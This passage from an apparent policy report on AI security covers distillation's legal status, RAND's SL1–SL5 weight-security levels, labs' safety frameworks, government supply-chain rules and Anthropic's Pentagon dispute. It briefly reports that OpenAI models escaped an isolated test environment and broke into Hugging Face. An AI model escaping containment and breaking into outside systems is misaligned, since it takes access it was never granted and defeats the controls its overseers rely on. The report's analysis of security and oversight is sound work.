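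Distillation is common. American labs distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and researchers everywhere train on other models' output. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies also face lawsuits from authors and artists who say the companies trained on their work without permission. These lawsuits make it awkward for the companies to complain about distillation.

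There is also a legal objection to the word "theft". Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies extracting abilities from American models, but she described the breach of terms of service as "a contractual violation". Companies normally have to sue over broken contracts, because police don't usually investigate them. A suit against a developer in Beijing that used false names would be slow and might recover nothing. Trade-secret law fits poorly too, because a company can hardly claim that an answer it sold to a customer is secret, and American law allows people to study a product to work out how it functions.

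The agencies reply that distillation itself is legitimate and useful, and that they object to covert, industrial-scale extraction by companies that evade restrictions and break the terms of use. Scale alone seems a weak argument, since a customer who pays for a million answers under its own name has at most broken its contract. Deception is a stronger argument because American trade-secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A model's hidden reasoning, which the provider withholds, is also much more likely to qualify as a secret than its answers are. No court appears to have decided whether distillation by deception can violate trade-secret law.

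Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to accept that some use of models falls short of theft when he threatened sanctions in July against campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to the organisations named on it. A company that wants the government to act should therefore keep more than a count of exchanges. It should also keep the false registration details, the records of accounts that came back after a ban, and any evidence of attempts to get at the hidden reasoning, because these distinguish the campaigns from ordinary heavy use.

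## Judging whether a company's own security is enough

A company that blocks distillation still has to stop people from stealing the weights themselves, and the protection it needs depends on who the thief is. Measures that stop a lone hacker may do little against an intelligence service. Anyone judging a company's security, such as a director, an investor or a government customer, should therefore first name the attacker it has to withstand.

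The best-known scale for judging a company's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND. Its five levels, SL1 to SL5, are each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. The researchers interviewed about 30 experts, including government officials and security staff at AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and worked out with the experts how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. They generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it stops.

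| Level | Attacker it should stop | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | A capable professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | About ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee | Few people with access, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme |
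| SL4 | A state-backed team of about 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that keep weights encrypted during use, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

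Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND meant the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a formal standard. No official body certifies that a company has reached SL3, so when a company claims a level, it is usually giving its own opinion.

### Checking a claim

Strong protection in one place doesn't make up for weak protection in another, because a thief needs only one way in. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence hackers had read its senior executives' email after guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor login, an SL1 measure. An assessor should therefore look for the lowest security level at which the company fails, rather than judge it by its most impressive purchase.

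A good first check is where the company keeps its model weights. In the talk *Security*, a lead author of a draft SL5 standard said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A company that allows this fails SL2, however secure its data centres are.

For SL3, the assessor should ask how many people can read the weights and request the list. Some of RAND's experts insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The better companies can avoid part of this disagreement by giving most staff software that lets them use a model without copying it. The assessor should also ask whether an outside team has tried to steal the weights from an ordinary employee's account, and what it took.

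At SL4, a limit on how fast data can leave the system is easy to check with arithmetic. A one-terabyte model is about 8 trillion bits. If the hardware lets out only one million bits a second, copying the model takes about 93 days, so the security team has three months to notice. But the same limit would let out only about 30,000 tokens of ordinary text a second, far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are worth the trouble.

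The number of independent layers of defence matters too. RAND asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer fails against a certain attacker one time in five, two independent layers fail together 4% of the time, and four 0.16% of the time. But four layers aren't independent if one administrator can switch them all off, because a foreign service could then defeat them by recruiting that administrator.

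A company can score well on protecting its model weights and still protect its training methods poorly. A 20-kilobyte note on how to train a model takes less than a fifth of a second to send at one million bits a second, and an engineer can also memorize it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has a separate five-level scale for such knowledge, partly because an insider can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. Ding took this kind of information from Google, and a recorder in a meeting room could also capture it.

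### Why the top level needs the government

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. No product on the market could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Eight of the 38 methods of theft were probably feasible for states but not for criminals, so a company that had only ever dealt with criminals might have no defence against them. Security officials told the researchers that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans from published incidents will underestimate its opponents.

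The experts agreed much less about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best ones. SL4 and SL5 are therefore based on informed but untested judgement.

Work since then has made SL5 more concrete. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, called for a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The group published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues), in March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though not all of them necessarily endorse it.

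Under the draft, a company would keep its most capable models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves that run only tested, digitally signed code. A physical limit would cap the data leaving each enclave, and staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

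The design is only for developing models and using them inside the company. It would mainly suit a lab that is close to automating AI research, where the model may be worth more as a researcher than as a product. A company that sells access to its best model over the internet could not keep that model at SL5 under this design.

AI may change which class an attacker belongs in. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from what it called a "highly isolated environment" during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, security engineer Matt Suiche said that leading models were "closing the gap with state-of-the-art attackers". If he is right, RAND's figures for people and money are already out of date, because ten criminals with good AI agents could attempt what used to take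 a hundred specialists. Because OpenAI was wrong about its own isolation, the incident is also a reason to test a company's claims about isolation.

### What the companies promise

None of the commitments below amounts to a promise to stop a leading state's top-priority operation.

| Company | Security it promises | What depends on other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its "ASL-3" protections or better | Security roughly at SL4 for more dangerous models |
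| Google | "Security Level 2+" for models with dangerous potential for misuse | It can accept less if its security matches that of similar models elsewhere |
| OpenAI (April 2025 framework) | A "High" standard made up of general principles, with no RAND level | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said they were not meant to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts a team needs to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic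 doesn't promise to meet this recommendation alone, but it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also promises ambitious research on defending against the best-resourced attackers.

This was a significant retreat. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

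Google's "2+" level is RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That puts it near SL3. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the 2025 version of the framework set SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company judge its security adequate if it equals or exceeds what others apply to similar models. Google argues that some measures benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

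SpaceX's xAI said in August 2025 that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker, a level of protection that is also roughly SL3.

Comparing a company's security with its competitors' makes some sense for model weights. If two companies have equally capable models and one protects its weights badly, a foreign service will steal from that one, and the other company's expensive defences will have done little for the public. The comparison is much less useful for a company with government customers, because its files on military work are not interchangeable with a rival's, and a Pentagon customer gains nothing if other companies are equally exposed. If every company measures itself against the others, they can also all remain poorly protected.

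*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern. It scores 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover risk management in general, not just security, and they predate the 2026 changes at Anthropic and Google. A company may also do more than it writes down. But phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

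An assessor should follow up with the company about any security commitment it publishes. A large customer can ask for the latest test reports under a non-disclosure agreement and write its security requirements into the contract.

### What money can't buy

A rich company can fix many weaknesses by spending more, but some of the protection at SL4 and SL5 depends on powers or information that a private firm doesn't have.

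According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. Without it, a company can't tell whether it is a state's top priority or a minor target, so it can't be sure what level of security it needs. A facility clearance helps a little, but the government may tell even a famous company nothing, as the Nvidia case showed.

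A company can't investigate its staff as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, based on how close a person gets to the model weights. Every employee would fill in a form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months. It would also interview people in the top two levels and their references. They call this the strongest approximation of government vetting that a private firm can manage, but leave open whether it is enough.

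AI companies also don't control their chip suppliers. SL5 calls for chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical access to the hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on the computer's main processor for this protection, and the makers of such chips don't promise that they will resist physical attacks. Designers have to add the missing features years before a chip goes on sale, so asking for them after a theft is far too late. A very large buyer has some influence over NVIDIA, but a startup that rents its chips has none.

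The rest of a data centre comes through long supply chains. Feith points to Foxconn, a trusted Taiwanese company that is central to building AI servers and has extensive operations in China. He also describes how Deye, a Chinese maker of power inverters, remotely disabled its equipment abroad during a commercial dispute in 2024. An attacker who could do that inside a data centre could halt a training run, even without stealing anything.

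A company can hire builders to meet the standard for rooms where US agencies handle intelligence, with shielding against radio signals and double doors that let one person through at a time. It is harder to get an independent judgement on whether the room is secure. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager would approve it, whereas the responsible agency approves a government facility. RAND also lists armed break-ins and military takeover, which no company could hold off alone, among the ways to steal model weights.

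Finally, a company has no right to hack its attackers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer, with no exception for victims who want to delete their stolen files. Bills to create one have failed in Congress. A company can sue, and Microsoft has often obtained court orders to seize internet domains that hackers were using, but a company can't impose sanctions, expel diplomats or disable a foreign agency's servers. The more than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important step in AI security. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and they disclose that several of their recommendations could benefit it. The deterrence strategy is probably not one of those recommendations.

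### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best-known cases made public in 2026 haven't changed that. OpenAI found no sign that Alfozan had taken any weights, and the Chinese distillation campaigns copied models' answers rather than their weights.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. In both cases the company had given outsiders a copy, so an assessor should ask about partners' and customers' copies as well as the company's own.

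The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only mildly reassuring. A thief can copy weights without removing the original, so the owner may never notice. State hackers often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and a company that did find a theft might have no duty to announce it. However, Chinese developers went to great trouble to distil American models in 2025 and 2026, which is some evidence that they didn't already have the weights. An intelligence service could still have stolen weights without sharing them with commercial companies.

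### Government information and Microsoft's engineers in China

It is easier to judge how well a company protects government information, because the government writes the rules and puts them in contracts. Defence contractors that hold controlled unclassified information generally have to meet 110 requirements in a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. In November 2025 the Defense Department began phasing in a scheme that will require many of them to prove this to an outside assessor. RAND includes the same standard among its SL3 measures for weights. An AI company that already meets it for its Pentagon work can therefore be asked whether the network that holds the weights meets it too.

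A company can also follow the rules on paper and still leave a serious gap, as Microsoft did. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, up to Impact Level 5. Department rules restricted who could handle such data, so the engineers described the work needed to a "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, who entered the commands.

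The arrangement was weak because many escorts knew far less about the systems than the engineers did. Some were low-paid former soldiers whom contractors had hired mainly for their clearances. One escort told ProPublica that they had to trust that the commands were harmless because they couldn't tell. A malicious engineer could have hidden a back door in the commands for a routine repair, and the escort would have entered them.

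Microsoft said that the engineers had no direct access to customer data, that escorts received training, and that it had explained the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later obtained a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department in 2025. The plan described escorts for staff without clearances but didn't mention that some of those staff were foreign or in China, so officials approved the arrangement without knowing the most important fact about it. ProPublica did not show that any of the engineers had stolen data or planted code.

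Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud within days of ProPublica's report on the practice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and in August he sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and required an outside audit. The department then barred vendors from using staff in China on its systems and told them to keep detailed records of what escorted foreign workers do. That December, Congress put the ban into the annual defence law and extended it to Russia, Iran and North Korea. These rules protect the Defense Department, but ProPublica found that Microsoft had also used engineers in China on cloud services for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

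An AI company could easily end up with a similar arrangement. If a model fails on a classified network at night, the person who understands the fault may be a foreign researcher without a clearance, and the cleared engineer on duty may type in whatever the researcher suggests. The SL5 draft also relies on escorts for vendors and other visitors to secure areas. An assessor should ask whether the escort could recognise a harmful command and, if possible, watch a real repair. Someone with the right skills could also review commands before they run, which would slow urgent repairs but catch more harmful commands than relying on the escort's clearance.

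### Whether large cloud companies do better than agencies

The Microsoft case doesn't mean that agencies would protect the data better themselves. Large cloud companies employ thousands of security specialists, update their systems centrally and see attacks on millions of customers. Even RAND notes that organisations gain various protections just by using modern cloud providers. Many agencies run old systems with small teams. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most background checks for security clearances, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people from its systems. US officials blamed China. In July 2025 hackers broke into SharePoint document servers that organisations ran on their own premises, including some at the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, but Microsoft's cloud version was not affected.

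This argument is strong when the attackers are criminals or the agency is badly run. It is weaker against a capable state, because a single failure at a cloud company exposes many customers at once. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge logins to customers' email accounts, including those of the Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. A government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture was inadequate. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, because the department was paying extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access.

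An agency or AI company that uses a cloud company's computers will probably be safer from most attackers than if it ran everything itself. It should still keep its own logs and have someone read them, and its contract should give it the right to know who maintains the systems and from which country.

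## Deciding on what terms to accept government help

A company should read an agreement with a security agency as carefully as a cloud contract, because the agency will want something in return. The White House put its offer of security partnerships and its conditions for AI suppliers in the same memorandum, NSPM-11. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the two are connected. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he writes that the government can't build the leading models itself, so it attracts the companies with contracts and security help and keeps them in line with the threat of ending contracts.

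### The conditions in NSPM-11

Section 2(c) of the White House memorandum covers AI systems that military and intelligence staff depend on. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company is able to stop them from using such a system, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This applies regardless of the company's intentions.

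A copy of a model on a closed classified network probably passes easily, because the vendor can't reach it. A model that runs on the vendor's own servers is a harder case, because the vendor can switch it off and routinely retires old versions, updates safety filters and slows down heavy users. On a strict reading, any of these actions could need approval.

The rule could also hinder counterintelligence. If a company finds that a foreign service has tampered with a model, it will want to withdraw the model at once, and a three-day wait for approval would leave soldiers relying on the compromised model. The contract should therefore name an official who can approve an emergency withdrawal at any hour, and list the routine changes the company can make with notice alone.

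Under section 3(b), agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2, even if the company is only a subcontractor. The memorandum doesn't define what counts as a pattern. Section 2 also covers much more than off-switches. One of its aims is to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay", so officials could conceivably accuse a lab of breaching it by holding a model back over safety concerns.

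Agencies can end a contract in two ways. In a termination for convenience, the government stops the work and pays for what has been done so far. In a termination for default, it treats the company as having broken the contract. The company may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, and the termination counts against it in later bids.

The head of an agency can grant a waiver for up to a year where national security requires it, and threat intelligence sharing is one of the listed grounds. An official could use this to keep warning an out-of-favour lab, but must report the waiver in writing to two senior White House advisers within 30 days, which some will prefer not to do. Strictly, section 3(b) applies only to contracts, and an FBI briefing doesn't involve one.

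### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began before NSPM-11, but it is the best test so far of what happens when a supplier refuses a condition. DCSA had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. DCSA granted the clearance even though Anthropic's terms already barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

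In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's wording, according to CEPA's *Setting AI Rules of Engagement*.

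The department reasonably worried that commanders would have to ask Anthropic for an exception to its limits in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects more generally to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

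On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the government would be calling the company a danger while also treating its product as indispensable. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March. The government normally applies that label only to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think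 we are very close here".

### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao; Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented |
| Law the Pentagon had used | A procurement law from 2010 on sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
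| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, and the law doesn't require a bad motive |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes, which broke the First Amendment | No, it acted because negotiations had failed |
| Result | Lin struck the designation down | The designation stands, so the department can remove Claude and bar it from department work |

The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the two laws use different words. But the courts disagree about why the government acted.

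The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude after delivery. Anthropic can't alter that copy, shut it down or see what staff type into it. It would probably have passed the test in section 2(c), yet it still lost in Washington. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply an altered update, which is true of every AI developer. The law firm asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off the government over unpaid bills would now be a supply chain risk too.

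Litigation was also slow. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing the war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had estimated that the contracts at risk were worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. It won in San Francisco six months to the day after the president's order, just as the phase-out he had set was due to end.

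On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had apparently not decided by 5 December. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026) thinks in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

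The government hasn't settled on one view of Anthropic. In June Trump no longer regarded the company as a threat, according to iTnews' *Trump no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that it was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that it wouldn't allow battlefield management or weapons development, which are much broader refusals than the two in the court record.

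### What happened to security cooperation

Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout. By April the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for finding software flaws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA was still using it in June, although Small Wars Journal called the arrangement legally murky. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in October that it would vet customers for its least restricted cyber tools together with the US government.

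Other agencies pulled back. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Axios reported that CISA got a briefing on Mythos but had no access to the model in April, though nobody has shown that the dispute was the reason.

Nearly all of this is help that Anthropic gave the government. There is much less public evidence about help that the government gave Anthropic, such as warnings about spies, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic lost any. The joint advisory on distillation in September repeated some of Anthropic's findings, which suggests that the two could still share threat information. Other companies may not get the same treatment, because the NSA badly wanted Mythos and a startup with an ordinary model would have much less to bargain with.

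### Terms for the product and for the help

The most useful precaution is to keep security help out of the sales contract. A separate agreement can list what the agency will share and with whom, and provide that the help continues if the company stops supplying AI or refuses to allow a particular use. It might also require 60 days' notice before the help ends and a final briefing on any active threat. An agency may refuse some of these terms, and the NSA's contractor services would still be tied to defence work. But a company that asks early will at least find out which help depends on its sales.

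Companies can usually enforce a federal contract in court, but not a memorandum of understanding. A cooperative research and development agreement, which federal laboratories sign with companies, is a good model for joint security work because the law behind it forbids the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets that the company provides.

The company should state any forbidden uses in the sales contract, before the customer depends on the model, and settle exceptions in advance so that nobody has to phone for permission. The contract should also list what the model refuses to do at the time of delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic fixed this, but government lawyers still brought it up in court. With an agreed list of refusals, the two sides could tell a known limit from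 tampering.

One person should speak for the company about military use. Michael's case against Anthropic included an unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, even though Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

A company that runs a classified system for an agency must also follow emergency security directives that the NSA can issue under NSPM-12, another presidential memorandum, according to National Law Review. The contract should specify who pays for urgent changes and what happens if a directive conflicts with a promise to another customer.

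Other companies' contracts also need checking. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that contractors whose agreements contain two standard supply chain clauses may have to find and report any use of Anthropic's products in government work. A lab in a similar dispute could therefore lose customers who have no complaint against it.

### Whether the FBI has people to send

An agency can agree to good terms and still lack the staff to carry them out. The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies* cites data that Senator Mark Warner obtained, showing that under its director, Kash Patel, the FBI moved nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement. Former agents said that specialists on China, Russia and Iran regularly took turns on immigration cases. Warner is a Democrat and a critic of the administration. The figure may also have changed, since it dates from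 before Jay Clayton became Director of National Intelligence. But it fits the more recent estimates that many counterintelligence squads are badly understaffed.

The FBI told The Bulwark that it was working with agencies across the government and preparing for AI's effect on counterintelligence. A White House official has also insisted that enforcement against technology theft continues. The Ding and OpenAI prosecutions partly support these claims, but both began with evidence that the companies brought to the FBI. Companies most need help finding spies they haven't noticed, and a short-staffed FBI is presumably weakest at that.

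The end of the Disruptive Technology Strike Force is also a loss, because it paired federal prosecutors with Commerce Department export investigators and coordinated the Ding prosecution. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which is only weeks old, may take over some of this work, but companies might not have local teams to call.

The Bulwark also reports that in the 1990s the FBI sent agents to Los Alamos to find out how China had obtained what looked like the design of an American nuclear warhead. Supervisors in the Albuquerque field office moved them to gangs and fugitives because counterintelligence ranked fourth among the office's priorities. Former officials blame a decision to shift power from headquarters to the field, and they think Patel is repeating it. An AI company that relies on field offices might therefore get good help in San Francisco and very little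 near a data centre in another state.

The FBI won't sign a promise to respond within a fixed time. It may confirm by email the names of an agent, a deputy and someone at headquarters, and the company should check these every few months because agents rotate. The company's own plan has to cover what the FBI won't promise. The company can keep a forensics firm on contract and decide in advance that its lawyer will call the local US attorney's office if the field office hasn't answered a serious report within a day.

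### Personnel files

An agency that helps with vetting may ask for employees' records. Most of the legal limits on this, and on what an employer may do with the result, are the same as for any other vetting. The FBI's immigration work adds a new risk. An engineer on a visa might agree to a check for ties to foreign intelligence and then find that immigration officers have the information. The Privacy Act gives visa holders little protection. There is no public evidence that this has happened at an AI company, but staff who fear it will be less willing to report a suspicious approach.

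The company should ask the agency to put in writing:

- the purpose of the check, and a ban on using the data for anything else
- who will see the records, and when the agency will delete them
- how an employee can correct a mistake
- whether immigration authorities can get the information

If the agency can't answer the last question satisfactorily, the company should send no files and instead ask for advice or a list of suspect organisations. The company should also tell employees about the arrangement before it starts, and require a subpoena or court order for anything outside the arrangement.

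### Customers' data

Security agencies will also be interested in what customers do with a model, because a foreign intelligence service may be one of them. As with distillation, a company can usually help by sharing technical signs without handing over anyone's conversations. According to its text on GovInfo, the 2015 information-sharing law, if Congress keeps it in force, doesn't compel a company to start sharing with the government. It also preserves existing contractual obligations, so a company is still bound by its promises to customers about their data.

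Information that a company shares with the government may spread further than the company expects. A White House programme lets approved private firms carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, and those firms can make agreements to receive threat intelligence from others. Steptoe's *Cyber Offensive* warns that this could draw in companies that never meant to take part. An AI company could find that an internet address it reported has become a target, or that the address belonged to one of its innocent customers. It should therefore forbid further use of the information without its consent, and ask the agency to mark the information with that restriction.

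Foreign customers have the most reason to worry about an AI company's ties to the US government. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 about NSA access to data from American internet companies hurt those companies' reputation abroad for years, and in 2020 the EU's highest court struck down a data-transfer agreement with the United States because of US surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying only lip service to civil liberties in NSPM-11. Foreign customers also risk losing access if the US government restricts exports. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and lifted them 18 days later. It also reports that public use of Claude surged after Anthropic's dispute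 with the Pentagon, so some customers may prefer a supplier that keeps its distance from the government.

A lab that keeps its distance from government can also leave its customers exposed, because a foreign intelligence service that gets into its network can read their data. The lab can limit its security agreement to its own staff, buildings and networks, and give agencies no access to customers' conversations. It can publish the main terms, promise to tell customers about government demands where the law allows, and let large customers keep their own stored records. Anthropic plans something similar for eligible companies that use its cyber tools.

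American courts could still order a US company to hand over the data, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that the company controls in any country. Customers can encrypt their stored transcripts with keys the company doesn't hold, but the model normally has to process each prompt unencrypted to answer it. A foreign ministry that wants to keep secrets from the US government would do better to run an openly released model on its own computers.

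## Weighing the policy proposals

Companies can bargain over the help that agencies already offer, but the proposals below would create new services or duties. None was in force by early December 2026. They differ in which companies they cover, what triggers them, whether a company can refuse, who leads and pays, and what happens to foreign staff.

Proposals that need an act of Congress have little time, because bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats will then have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. President Trump can still veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring expects a push for laws on the safety of advanced models but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects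 For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Feith's counterintelligence threshold

Within a few months, a startup can go from obscurity to holding technology that Chinese intelligence badly wants, for example when a prototype suddenly works. Feith calls this point the "counterintelligence threshold" and says that Washington has no systematic way to notice when a company crosses it. Officials tend to find out when the company wins a defence contract, suffers an intrusion or discovers an insider.

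Under his plan, the intelligence agencies would work with the FBI and several departments to identify such companies. The government would offer each one better threat intelligence, a designated counterintelligence contact, a voluntary security assessment, and advice on insiders and foreign investors. Only companies that receive classified information or sensitive contracts would take on stronger duties. For the leading AI labs, he wants a lasting "security compact" in which the government would supply classified intelligence, help with vetting, and coordinate quickly after incidents, and the labs would meet serious standards for access and monitoring.

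This would address the biggest weakness of the present system, which is that it mostly protects companies that hold government secrets. But Feith doesn't define the threshold. Computing power is the obvious candidate because it is easy to measure. By 2024, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), 10^26 training operations had become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny of a model. A computing threshold like that would miss a 30-person startup with a clever training method. Officials deciding case by case could include the startup, but they would also have a reason to keep files on hundreds of firms that have done nothing wrong. A list of every company over the threshold would also be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Companies could nominate themselves instead, though founders often don't notice early enough that they need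 help.

Agencies may also lack the staff. DCSA's figures imply that proper oversight takes roughly one employee for every seven facilities. At that ratio, overseeing 500 companies would take about 70 people. That isn't many for the federal government, but the FBI is already short of experienced counterintelligence agents, who are harder to find than reviewers.

### A centre for sharing threat information

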